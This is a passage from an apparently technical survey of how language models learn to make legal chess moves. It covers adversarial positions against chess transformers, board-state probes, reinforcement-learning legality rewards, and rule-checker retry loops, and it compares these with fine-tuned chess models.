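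These failures also show that the independence calculation can greatly underestimate how often games fail. If 99.98% of moves are legal, it predicts an illegal move in about 3% of games that run for 140 moves after the opening. The Lichess model trained on all legal moves failed in 91.6% of games when it played both sides.

The main version of the lookahead attack succeeded in only about 38% of games against the Lichess next-token model, a much lower rate than against the other models. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model's strong preference for good moves kept pulling games back towards familiar positions, so they replaced the recorded openings with random legal moves. The attack then succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 such moves, 78.5% after 40 and 86.4% after 60. Even the random opponent's success rate rose to 49.5% after 60 moves. The model was the same in all these tests, so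 the familiar positions had been hiding its errors.

How a program chooses tokens also affects how often it fails. When the same model sampled from its four most probable tokens, as a chatbot might, the lookahead attack succeeded in 65.4% of games from the original openings. When White played the model's own most probable moves, the failure rate rose from 28.7% to 62.3%.

The most common errors for all models included trying to move a piece that had no legal move, for example because it was blocked or the king was in check. They also included moves such as jumping over another piece or castling illegally. Models trained on random games or on all legal moves did worst on king moves, while the next-token models trained on large curated sets did worst on pawn moves.

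### Reading the board from inside the model

Some of these errors could come from a wrong picture of the board, so researchers have tested whether the network represents the position internally. They use a probe, a small classifier that predicts which piece, if any, stands on each square from the network's internal numbers after a move. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* describes an influential experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a 25-million-parameter model on records of the board game Othello. Probes recovered the position accurately, although the model had seen only lists of moves.

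A successful probe shows that a model's internal numbers encode the board, but the model might not use that information. Li's team therefore altered the numbers to encode a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match. Karvonen reported similar results for chess. These results suggest that the models' moves depend on the board they encode.

Balogh and Jelasity found no role for the internal board representation in how most of their models choose moves. One of their attacks picks the legal move that makes the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the model relied on that board, its moves should have become worse. The attack made the probe less accurate, but against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games it succeeded in 54.1% of games, less often than random play. The comparison is not quite even, since games under this attack were much shorter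 and fewer of them can have reached the 150-move limit.

Of the illegal moves that this attack made the Lichess next-token model play, 81% were also illegal on the board that the probe recovered, so a wrong reading of the board cannot explain them. The other 19% would have been legal on that board.

Half of the 24 models also had the probe attached during training, so that training improved board reading and move prediction together. For the Lichess next-token model, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97% of squares to practically 100%. Yet the share of illegal moves in unseen games stayed about the same, at 0.17% compared with 0.15% without joint training. Under the board-confusing attack, only 2% of the jointly trained model's illegal moves would have been legal on the recovered board.

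The researchers also compared two directions of change in the models' internal numbers, one that would improve the probe and one that would improve the next move. In all the models, the two were almost at right angles. This only rules out a strong link between the two tasks, because the internal numbers form a space of 768 dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly always close to right angles.

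The earlier experiments and this one may not conflict. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the network's last layer, just before it produces a move. A network could use a representation of the board in its middle layers and carry an unused copy through to the last one. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2025) argues that next-token training can produce a causal model of the game. It bases this on the mathematics of attention, which these networks use to combine information from different tokens, and tests the idea on Othello and chess. This claim concerns how the model relates moves to one another, so it could hold even if the copy of the board in the last layer has no effect on the move.

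Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, test position tracking separately from the choice of legal moves. Their benchmark draws on 1,010 million real games, and the model must give the exact board after a sequence of moves. A good score would not guarantee legal play, because a model can track the board accurately and still output an illegal move.

### Unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model that receives the board directly, so it does not have to reconstruct the board from the moves. They trained it on roughly 525 million positions, each labelled with the best move Stockfish found, and nothing in the setup forced its moves to be legal. They removed from the training data every position in which one side had more pieces of one type than a player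 starts with, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece.

They then tested the model on familiar boards and on several kinds that it had never seen.

| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% |
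| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions (back row shuffled under certain conditions) | 96.45% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks against a bare king | 90.2% |

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the model has learned rules it can apply well beyond its training data, and the results largely support this. In the unfamiliar puzzles, the model's only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which may not move because they shield their own king from attack. It made such moves in four of the 342 positions with a pinned piece. Even on the boards crowded with knights, it moved illegally less than 10% of the time. The general-purpose models that Pleiss and colleagues tested on scattered pieces with little reasoning did so far more often, though the boards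 were different.

But the shuffled starting positions are an easy test, because the pawns stand on their usual squares and moving the king's pawn two squares forward is always legal. A player who knew only that move would score 100%, but the model made an illegal move in about 34 of the 959 Chess960 positions. It had learned much more about chess than that one move, but it did not apply what it had learned reliably.

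The perfect scores on familiar boards each come from 1,000 positions, so they don't rule out occasional errors. A model that makes no errors in 2,000 trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. In complete games of standard chess, 99.92% of the model's moves were legal.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar positions after pawn promotions may account for the 0.08% of moves that were illegal. Such positions made up 0.29% of the boards the model had to move on. If it failed on them about as often as on the unfamiliar game positions in the table, up to 2.8% of the time, they would produce an overall error rate of about 0.008%, a tenth of the actual rate. Most of the illegal moves therefore probably came from familiar positions.

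The researchers also had the model play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. It made legal moves 95.96% of the time, even though every game began from a board unlike any in training. Nobody searched for the boards on which this model does worst, as Balogh and Jelasity did for their model, so its rate on some boards could be lower than 90.2%, the lowest in the chosen tests.

### How much a high average can tell

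In some games, it is easy to make legal moves most of the time. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, so a program that picks columns at random without looking at the board makes only legal moves until a column fills up. Chess is much harder, and a model needs a good deal of information about the position to make legal moves 99.8% of the time. But that average includes many boards on which most plausible moves are legal, so a model with a high average can still fail completely on rare boards.

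The average legal-move rate is still the right number for planning a rule layer. At 99.85%, a checker would reject about one move in 670, so retries would add very little computation as long as the games resemble the test games. An engineer who wanted to omit the checker would need to know how the model behaves on the worst boards an opponent can reach, because an opponent has every reason to look for those boards in a contest where an illegal move forfeits the game.

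More games and a fuller training target reduced the average error in several of these experiments, but every model could still produce illegal moves. None of the models was explicitly penalized for illegal moves, so the results show the limits of learning from examples. They don't show whether rewarding legal moves directly would work better.

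## Rewarding legal moves by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can target illegal moves directly, whereas training on game records makes them rarer only as a side effect. The model proposes moves, a rule checker scores them, and the trainer makes the legal ones more probable. Most recent experiments of this kind use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training language models on mathematics. GRPO is a policy gradient method, like the one used to train the harvesting agents, but it compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

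### How GRPO works

Take the bishop on f1 again, where the model gives 0.50 to b5, 0.30 to the blunder a6, 0.15 to the illegal g2 and 0.05 to the illegal g1. The trainer shows the model this position several times and samples a group of answers, for example b5, a6, g2 and b5. The checker gives each legal move a score of 1 and each illegal move −1, so the group's average is 0.5. The trainer then computes an advantage for each answer:

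A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / std,

where r(i) is the answer's score and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.87. The three legal answers get an advantage of 0.58 and g2 gets −1.73. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one.

Two safeguards limit how much the model changes. The trainer stops rewarding a shift in a token's probability once it passes a limit in one update, often about 20%. To preserve the model's existing abilities, the trainer also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually a frozen copy made before this training.

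The blunder a6 gets the same advantage as b5, because a reward based only on legality is the same for all legal moves, good or bad. The size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages either. If illegal moves scored −10 instead of −1, the deviations from the average and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor, leaving the advantages at 0.58 and −1.73. A larger penalty matters only when the reward includes other terms that it can outweigh.

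The model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same, and such groups become more common as it improves. When illegal moves have a total probability of 0.20, about 41% of groups of four contain only legal moves, and this rises to about 92% when the probability falls to 0.02.

### What a penalty can achieve in theory

Suppose that each illegal move costs c points and that b is the strength of the pull. For a single position, the trainer is looking for the probabilities q(i) that maximise

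Σ q(i) r(i) − b Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i)),

where p(i) are the starting probabilities and r(i) is −c for an illegal move and 0 for a legal one. The first sum is the average reward. The second measures the distance from the starting model and is zero when nothing has changed. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the maximum lies where the derivative with respect to every q(i) has the same value:

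r(i) − b log(q(i)/p(i)) − b = constant.

Solving for q(i) gives

q(i) = p(i) × exp(r(i)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum thus multiplies each illegal move's probability by exp(−c/b), leaves the legal moves as they were, and then rescales everything.

In the example, the illegal moves start with a total probability of 0.20. If c/b is 5, the factor is 0.0067, which reduces this to 0.0013. Dividing by the new total of 0.8013 gives about 0.17%. If every move carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one illegal move in 40 moves would be about 6.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

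| c/b | Illegal share per move | Chance of an illegal move in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 20% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 97% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| infinite (mask) | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the penalty acts as a mask. b5 stays five-thirds as likely as a6 at every value of c/b, so in theory a pure legality penalty is an incomplete mask and does not improve the quality of the legal moves. If the trainer removes the pull altogether, nothing preserves that ratio, and a model that always played a6 here would earn the full reward.

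The formula describes the best possible result for a position whose probabilities training can adjust freely. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, uses only the moves it samples, and adjusts weights that all positions share. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the effective penalty varies from group to group. The formula does not cover positions outside the training set, where the model may have learned the rule badly or not at all.

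### Other training penalties

GRPO can penalise an illegal move only after the model has produced it. A trainer who has a list of the legal or illegal moves can instead build the penalty into an ordinary loss, without sampling moves from the model.

Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. For g2, which has a probability of 0.15, this adds 0.16. At a probability of 0.99, it would add 4.6. The term lowers the probability of the tokens the trainer has listed and spreads the freed probability over all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the list contains g2 but not g1, some of the freed probability goes to g1.

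Semantic loss instead depends only on the total probability of all illegal outputs, P. It is −log(1 − P), which is 0.22 in the example. The simple λP penalty has almost no gradient when nearly everything the model produces is illegal. With semantic loss, the gradient that lowers an illegal move's score equals the move's probability, so training still works on a model that starts out very badly. The trainer has to add up the probabilities of all allowed outputs, which is easy for thirty or so legal chess moves but hard for every valid document in some format.

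A third method trains on preference pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. With b5 preferred and the illegal g2 rejected, the loss in the common version, direct preference optimisation, is

−log σ(b × [log(q(b5)/p(b5)) − log(q(g2)/p(g2))]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Its derivation starts from the exponential formula above and solves it for the reward. The loss falls as the model's preference for b5 over g2 grows beyond that of the starting model. But only the comparison between the two counts. The loss also falls if both probabilities drop and g2 drops faster, and the freed probability may then go to g1, which the pair doesn't mention.

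### Both remedies on the same chess models

In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) applied a legality reward and a mask to the same family of chess models. They started from Karvonen's model and trained ten copies, each on the games of one grandmaster, such as Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura. They also combined the five best copies into one model that uses two of them at a time.

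Each model played ten runs of 100 games against Stockfish at level 0. This is Stockfish's weakest setting and corresponds to an amateur rating of about 1,320. A win earned one point and a draw half a point, and a model forfeited the game on its first illegal move. Scores are percentages of the possible points.

Native legality, which Frisoni and colleagues measure as the share of games a model finished without an illegal move, ranged from about 78% to 87%. These figures are not comparable with the 99.8% reported for Karvonen's model, which is a per-move rate. If each game had 40 moves and errors were independent, they would correspond to roughly 99.4% to 99.7% per move.

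During reinforcement learning, the trainer sampled eight candidate moves in each position. A legal move received a reward of 1. An illegal move received 0.5 minus its distance from the nearest legal move, measured by how many characters differed and scaled from 0 to 1. If the model wrote Nf6 where Ne6 was legal, one character in three was wrong and the reward was about 0.17. Badly formed notation lowered the reward by another point.

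This partial credit lets GRPO rank the answers even when all eight are illegal. However, the ranking is based on spelling rather than chess, so in such a group, training raises the probability of the illegal move spelled most like a legal one.

The average reward rose for all ten models during 6,000 steps of training, but it ended between 0.006 and 0.498, far below the 1 that consistently legal play would earn. Under the scoring formula, even the highest of these averages means that at least a fifth of the sampled moves were still illegal or badly formed. Training used moves sampled for variety, whereas the test games used the model's most probable move. The typical share of test games without an illegal move rose for nine of the ten models.

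Better legality did not bring more points. The table shows average scores against Stockfish level 0.

| Models | Untreated | Legality reward | Mask | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five best | 64.1 | 63.6 | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| Combined model | 69.7 | 69.1 | 78.1 | 78.7 |

Avoiding forfeits can explain the mask's gain of 13 points. Without the mask, the models forfeited between 13% and 22% of their games. If they had scored 77% in those games, as they did overall with the mask, they would have gained 10 to 17 points.

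More surprisingly, the reward did not raise the score. Averaged over the five best models, losses fell from 27.9% to 25.9% of games, as expected with fewer forfeits. But wins also fell, from 56.2% to 53.0%, while draws rose from 15.9% to 21.1%. Frisoni and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards caution. The formula does not account for such a shift, since it leaves the relative probabilities of legal moves unchanged. One possible cause is that the model uses the same weights for every board. A quiet move that is legal on many boards earns the reward more reliably than a sharp one that is legal on only a few, so training may have favoured quiet moves in general.

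Frisoni and colleagues call the two remedies complementary because using both scored highest for four of the five models and for the combined model. The evidence for this is thin, since the improvements over the mask alone were all below one point, while a single model's score typically varied by three to five points between runs. The experiment does show that this legality reward recovered very little of what the mask recovered. A longer training run or a simpler reward might have done better.

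A model's ability to choose legal moves on its own still matters where the player cannot add a mask. Frisoni and colleagues cite Kaggle's Game Arena, a public contest that gives models no list of legal moves and allows three retries before a model forfeits.

### Legality rewards for general-purpose models

The grandmaster models could already play most games legally. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) started with a much weaker player, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B. After supervised training on 12,002 annotated chess positions, the model chose a legal move in only 38 of 100 test positions. GRPO raised this to 52. In a second version, which did part of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, GRPO raised the count from 48 to 61. A later test of that version on 1,000 positions gave 56.7%, so the real gain was probably a little smaller. Because these rates are per move,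 even a model at 61% would almost never finish a game without an illegal move.

Some of the gain may come from the model no longer falsely declaring checkmate, rather than from learning more about how the pieces move. Before GRPO, the two versions made this false claim in 28 and 19 of the 100 positions, and afterwards in none. The reward treated the claim the same as an illegal move, and a model can stop making it without learning anything else about the rules.

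These results are far from the theoretical optimum. Kshirsagar gave illegal moves −1 and every legal move more than 0, with a pull of strength 0.02, so c/b was at least 50. The formula then gives an illegal share of less than one in a billion billion, but the actual share was 39% in the better version. The pull cannot explain this gap, so the cause must be the training itself, which lasted only 150 steps for that version and sampled four answers per position.

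In a small enough game, rewarding legal moves can eliminate illegal ones. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small language models on tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions. With GRPO, legality on held-out positions reached up to 100%. But when the board was drawn as a grid of characters instead of described in words, the top model's share of best moves dropped from 73% to 44%, and legal-move accuracy also fell. The rules and positions were the same, so part of what the models had learned was specific to the verbal description. A program that checks whether a square is empty needs a parser for each format, but once it has one, it makes no such errors.

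Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, also used GRPO on chess, but their prompts already listed every legal move. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 puzzle positions. One version of the reward gave a point only for the solution move. The other used a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move. They added small rewards for output format and for using English, but none for legality.

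With the second reward, the models generally did better, but all levelled off at about 25% to 30% of puzzles solved. Chess models rated 1,800 solve about 66%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of chess knowledge that reinforcement learning could not supply. In a separate test, none of the models they tried could give the correct board position after one to five moves.

When Hwang and colleagues removed the list of legal moves from the prompt, the models learned nothing meaningful. This experiment did not test whether a reward can teach the rules. A model that rarely finds a legal move will often produce groups of answers in which no move is rewarded, and under GRPO it learns nothing about chess from those groups. A reward for legality would at least have separated the legal answers from the illegal ones. The study also measured solved puzzles, not legal moves, so its results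 do not show how often a trained model chooses a move that is not on the list. Some of the untrained models in *ChessArena* did so more than 5% of the time.

### Effects on move quality, reasoning and other abilities

Trainers often want good moves as well as legal ones, and how they combine the two goals affects what the model learns. Kshirsagar first added a reward for legality to one for quality. The model improved at legality, the easier part, but the quality of its moves fell below what it had been before reinforcement learning.

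He then made legality a precondition. An illegal move earned −1, and a legal move earned exp(−L/120), where L is the loss compared with Stockfish's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. If b5 is the best move and a6 loses a bishop, worth three pawns, b5 earns 1 and a6 earns about 0.08. In the group b5, a6, g2 and b5, a6 then scores below the average of 0.27, so training makes it less likely even though it is legal. This change stopped the decline but did not improve play, as the models found Stockfish's best move in 9% or 10% of positions both before and after GRPO.

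Training was also sensitive to the learning rate. When Kshirsagar used a higher one for the version that reasons in vectors, its rate of legal moves collapsed as soon as the model began to change from its starting point.

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's written reasoning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several chess tasks, using a variant of GRPO without the pull. Its moves improved, and its reasoning contained fewer false claims about the board. But if the model had first learned to name the best move immediately, its explanations after reinforcement learning often did not match the move it chose. Models that had first learned to write out a sequence of several good moves mostly kept their reasoning and answers consistent. The rewards depended on the final answer, so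 they did not directly discourage a mismatch.

The finished model also played poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect that their training positions, mostly from the middle and end of games, weakened its opening play.

Chess training need not damage a model's other abilities, a risk of fine-tuning that Lou and colleagues raised. *ChessArena* reports that Qwen3-8B improved in coding, mathematics and logical reasoning, and held steady elsewhere, after training on chess discussions and recorded games and then with GRPO. That result covers the whole training process, so it does not isolate the effect of rewarding legal moves.

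## A chess-trained model against a general model with a checker

The grandmaster models that Frisoni and colleagues tested could all play chess before they received a reward or a mask. More often, an engineer starts with a general model and must choose between training it for the task and adding a checker. In May 2026, Tang compared these options using the same starting weights, those of RedPajama 3B, a model from 2023. The trained model was ChessGPT, a version of RedPajama that another team had fine-tuned on chess text. Tang also connected the original RedPajama to two checkers and let it try up to ten times per move.

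With the checkers, RedPajama's share of legal moves rose from 19.3% to 95.3%, and its share of best moves from 1.2% to 21.2%. Tang calls these gains comparable to those from fine-tuning, "at a fraction of the cost". But the model had only one try without the checkers and up to ten with them, and one of the checkers is a chess engine, so only part of the gain can come from enforcing the rules.

### The models and the puzzles

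In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained RedPajama on 17.5 million online games, 3 million games between chess engines and 3.2 million puzzles, along with chess books, blogs and forum posts. They used no penalty for illegal moves, but they included 1.9 million exercises built with python-chess, some of which involved finding the legal moves in a position, so part of the training signal came from a rule checker.

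In the test from the bishop example, the model completes a half-written move. RedPajama succeeded in 23% to 52% of real games, depending on their length, and ChessGPT-Base succeeded in about 98% to 99.5%. ChessGPT-Chat, a version further trained on conversations, did slightly worse on most of these tests.

Tang used 300 puzzles, 100 each with a forced mate in one, two and three moves. Each move the solver must find counts as one position, so the puzzles contain 600 positions. Percentages in this section are of positions unless labelled as percentages of puzzles. The puzzles came from the Lichess database, which also supplied ChessGPT's training puzzles. Some test positions may have been in its training data, which would inflate its scores.

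Each prompt gave the board as a line of text and asked for the single best move. Tang used four methods:

- one try;
- one try with a hint that states how many moves away the mate is;
- ten plain tries, with success if any of the ten answers is right;
- up to ten tries with feedback from the checkers.

The hint cut RedPajama's share of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1%, but raised that of OpenLLaMA 3B, a general model of similar size, from 5.5% to 20.0%. The low baseline for the headline gain therefore depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

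### The loop with two checkers

Tang's loop follows LLM-Modulo, a design by Kambhampati and colleagues that pairs a language model with outside checkers. One checker tests whether the answer is a legal move. In one of Tang's examples, the model answers Rxc7, a capture that no rook on the board can make. The program rejects it and sends the model a list of all 50 legal moves.

If the move is legal, another checker uses Stockfish to test whether the move improves the evaluation of the position. In a position with a forced mate in three, the move has to leave a forced mate in two. In the example for this checker, Black can mate at once with a rook, but the model outputs a bishop move. The program returns a message that the position is a mate in one, that the bishop move gives up the mate, and that the model should choose from the 32 other legal moves. The model then outputs the rook move.

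The loop ends when a move passes both checkers or the model has had ten tries. If the model repeats its previous move, the program adds no new feedback, which keeps the prompt from growing. After three answers in a row without a valid move, the program deletes all the feedback and starts again from the original prompt.

### Legality with the same number of tries

The table includes OpenLLaMA because it is the base model of ChessLLM, a fine-tuned model whose moves were reportedly legal 99.11% of the time. Tang could not test ChessLLM itself because its developers had not released it.

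| Model | Legal, one try | Legal, ten plain tries | Legal, feedback | Best move, one try | Best move, ten plain tries | Best move, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5% | 51.5% | 81.3% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 50.8% | 95.3% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 27.9% | 58.7% | 33.8% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 21.3% | 38.0% | 29.6% |

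The best-move figures are midpoints of 99% confidence intervals. These midpoints are slightly closer to 50% than the raw percentages. Stockfish found the right move in every position but is listed at 99.5% in Tang's results. RedPajama's 1.2% corresponds to about 4 correct positions out of 600.

Giving RedPajama ten tries without feedback raises its legality rate from 19.3% to 50.8%, which accounts for 31.5 of the 76 percentage points in the headline gain. The feedback accounts for the other 44.5. But the feedback lists every legal move, and the model can satisfy the legality checker by copying any of them, so the 95.3% probably largely measures how reliably RedPajama copies from a list. Tang did not put the list in the first prompt, where it might have raised legality on a single try.

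The comparison with fine-tuning also depends on the number of tries. RedPajama with feedback finds a legal move in 95.3% of positions, versus 83.7% for the fine-tuned ChessGPT-Base on a single try. When ChessGPT-Base also gets ten tries, it finds a legal move in 99.5% of positions without any feedback, the highest rate of the four models. It fails in 3 of the 600 positions, compared with 28 for RedPajama with feedback.

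Tang recommends evaluating chess models on single tries, because tournament players do not get ten. For a system with a rule layer, ten tries can be a fair test of legality, since the rejected moves never reach the opponent. A fair comparison would then give the fine-tuned model ten tries too.

### How much the chess engine contributes

RedPajama found the best move ten times as often with feedback as with plain tries. The engine can account for this difference, but a legality checker cannot, because it treats b5 and a6 alike. Stockfish alone solved all 600 positions, even with only 0.05 seconds per move, so a program with access to Stockfish does not need the language model to find the best move.

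RedPajama may not have contributed any chess knowledge. Suppose its first answer is illegal and it then picks nine different moves at random from the list. If one of 33 legal moves is right, as in the example with the rook mate, it will find that move 27% of the time (9 in 33). With 50 legal moves, the figure is 18%. RedPajama's 21.2% lies between these. The two example boards may not be typical and RedPajama may have repeated some moves, but random guessing could plausibly score this high when the checker has the answer.

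*Rule-Guided Feedback* (2025) uses a similar arrangement for mate-in-one puzzles. Its examiner, also a language model, receives the correct move in its prompt and is told not to mention it to the model solving the puzzle.

Tang reports no test with the legality checker alone, which would be a rule layer in the strict sense, but the one-try results allow a rough estimate of its effect. ChessGPT-Base made a legal move in 502 positions and the right move in about 166 of them, or 33%. If it were equally accurate in the other positions once it found a legal move, a rule layer would raise its overall accuracy from about 28% to 33%. The same calculation for RedPajama gives a rise from 0.7% to about 3%, but is based on only four correct answers.

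ChessGPT-Base's 58.7% with ten plain tries also depends on an engine, because Tang counts a position as solved if any of the ten answers is right. Bay and Yearick (2026) call such a share coverage in *When More Sampling Hurts* and distinguish it from selection, the task of choosing which answer to return. Coverage grows with more tries, but a program benefits only if it has a verifier that recognises a correct answer. Python-chess is enough to recognise a legal move, but recognising the best move requires something like Stockfish, so 58.7% does not show how well ChessGPT-Base would play with only a rule layer.

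### Why feedback did worse than plain tries

With ten tries allowed, ChessGPT-Base was 25 points less accurate when it received feedback than when it was simply asked again. Tang suggests that fine-tuning had already put part of the verifier's signal into the model's weights. That could explain why feedback would add little, but not why accuracy was lower with feedback.

Feedback worked poorly on the roughly 434 positions that ChessGPT-Base does not solve on its first try. Ten plain tries raised the total solved by about 43% of that number, while feedback raised it by only about 8%. Random picks from the list would have done better, at 18% to 27% by the earlier calculation. These percentages are approximate because they compare separate runs.

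One likely reason is that feedback adds a rejected move and dozens of alternatives to the prompt, so it looks little like the game records and articles in ChessGPT-Base's training data. Plain tries all start from the same clean prompt. ChessGPT-Chat, which had also learned from conversations, dropped less, from 38.0% with plain tries to 29.6% with feedback.

The loop may also get stuck. When the model repeats a move, the prompt stays the same, so the model is likely to repeat the move again. Counting the different moves among the ten answers would help show which explanation matters more.

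A list of legal moves could do much less harm to RedPajama's play, because its own guesses were so poor that almost any move picked from the list was an improvement. An engineer who adds a checker to a capable model should therefore test plain retries before adding feedback.

### Testing whether the tries are independent

If every try had the same chance of being legal in every position, the one-try results would predict the results for ten plain tries.

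| Model | Legal on one try | Predicted within ten | Observed within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5% | 43% | 51.5% |
| RedPajama 3B | 19.3% | 88% | 50.8% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | over 99.99% | 94.8% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | over 99.99% | 99.5% |

Three of the models fall short of the prediction, RedPajama by far the most. Differences between positions can produce such a shortfall. If p(i) is the chance of a legal move in position i, the share of positions with at least one legal move in k tries is

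1 − average of (1 − p(i))^k,

which is the formula that *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses for repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty. Bay and Yearick prove that such differences can only lower the success rate below the simple prediction.

RedPajama's figures would fit a model that has no chance of producing a legal move in about half of the positions and a 38% chance per try in the others. The real chances probably vary more than that, but the failures seem to cluster heavily in certain positions.

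Clustering cannot explain why OpenLLaMA did better than predicted. To reach 51.5% within ten tries, it would have to average at least 7.0% per try, and more if its failures cluster. Luck may account for part of the gap, because the measured rate of 5.5% comes from 33 legal moves in 600 positions, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%.

A difference in sampling temperature is another possible cause. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. Tang gives a temperature of 0.7 for the two methods with ten tries but doesn't give one for single tries. If the single tries used a temperature of zero, a model whose most probable answer was not a move would fail every time, while sampling at 0.7 would sometimes produce a legal move.

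For RedPajama, more randomness might instead lower the chance of a legal move on each try, in which case clustering would explain less of the shortfall. Separately reporting how often the first of the ten tries was legal would show how much the temperature matters.

### When the tries run out

A reject-and-retry layer with a correct checker can guarantee that the program never plays an illegal move, but the model may still fail to propose a legal one. RedPajama with feedback produced no legal move in ten tries in 28 of the 600 positions. If each of 40 moves in a game independently carried that risk, this would happen at least once in 85% of games, compared with 18% for ChessGPT-Base with plain tries.

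This problem extends beyond small models from 2023. *LLM Chess* found in 2025 that many state-of-the-art models struggled to complete games, even against a weak opponent.

Raising the limit on tries helps less than the simple prediction suggests. If tries were independent, RedPajama would find a legal move in 98.6% of positions within 20 tries. Bay and Yearick use a beta distribution to model differences in difficulty, and fitting one to RedPajama's results for one and ten tries gives an estimate of only about 59% within 20 tries and 74% within 100. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) likewise found that for most tasks and models, the share of solved problems grows with repeated sampling according to a form of power law. If RedPajama has no chance of finding a legal move in half of the positions, more tries won't help there.

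Tang writes that a verifier can guarantee the correctness of the final output. This is true of any move that passes both checkers, but RedPajama produced such a move in only about 21% of positions. In the rest, the loop as described ends without an accepted move. The 95.3% figure counts every position in which at least one answer was legal, even if the engine rejected that answer.

If the engine has rejected every legal answer but the program has to move anyway, it can still play one of those answers. In Tang's test, this would cover most of the remaining positions. If the model has found no legal move, the program can pick one at random from its list of legal moves, though that move will probably be weak. If the program has access to the model's probabilities, it can instead apply a mask that excludes illegal moves, which always yields a legal move if one exists.

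### The cost of tries and the cost of training

Tang claims that the loop costs a fraction of fine-tuning but gives no figures. Feng and colleagues collected and processed millions of games and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on them, while the loop requires no training. But training happens only once, while the loop uses more computation with every move. RedPajama used all ten tries in about 79% of positions, so it averaged at least eight tries per position, each with a prompt that the feedback could make longer. By Tang's figures, ChessGPT-Base with a legality checker would usually need only one try.

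Tang's small chess model, KinGPT, has 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as RedPajama, and learned only from positions paired with their best moves. One version, KinGPT-Chimera, trained on about 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles. On a single try, it made a legal move in 99.5% of the test positions and found the best move in 84.6%, far ahead of RedPajama with both checkers.

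By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. KinGPT-Chimera processed 500 billion characters in training, so its training took about 7.5 × 10^19 operations. If each RedPajama try uses 300 tokens, eight tries take about 1.3 × 10^13. Training KinGPT-Chimera would then take as much computation as running the loop on about 5.6 million positions, or 140,000 games of 40 moves each. The loop would take less computation for a hobbyist, while a busy chess server would save computation by training the small model. The estimate leaves out the computation used by Stockfish and any savings from reusing computation between tries.

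The result also depends on the training data. KinGPT-Beaver, which trained on 54,681 positions from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself, made legal moves in only 28.3% of the test positions. A version trained only on puzzles reached 98.5%. Tang attributes KinGPT-Beaver's low score to the type of positions in its training data, but the puzzle version also trained on 244 times as many positions, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the type of data from the effect of the amount.

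In another test with 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT-Chimera found the right first move 70.3% of the time. C1-4B, a fine-tuned language model about 160 times its size, scored 53.6%, though on a different sample. Tang takes KinGPT's results as evidence that high puzzle scores can come from matching patterns, without a broader understanding of chess.

KinGPT can only solve chess puzzles, whereas RedPajama keeps its other abilities when it works with a checker. Tang therefore considers the loop more flexible, since an engineer can replace the chess checker with one for code or mathematics. This advantage depends on a reliable checker already existing for the new task.

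## A rule checker written by the language model itself

Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in Kaggle's Game Arena chess contest, which allowed three retries and provided no list of legal moves.

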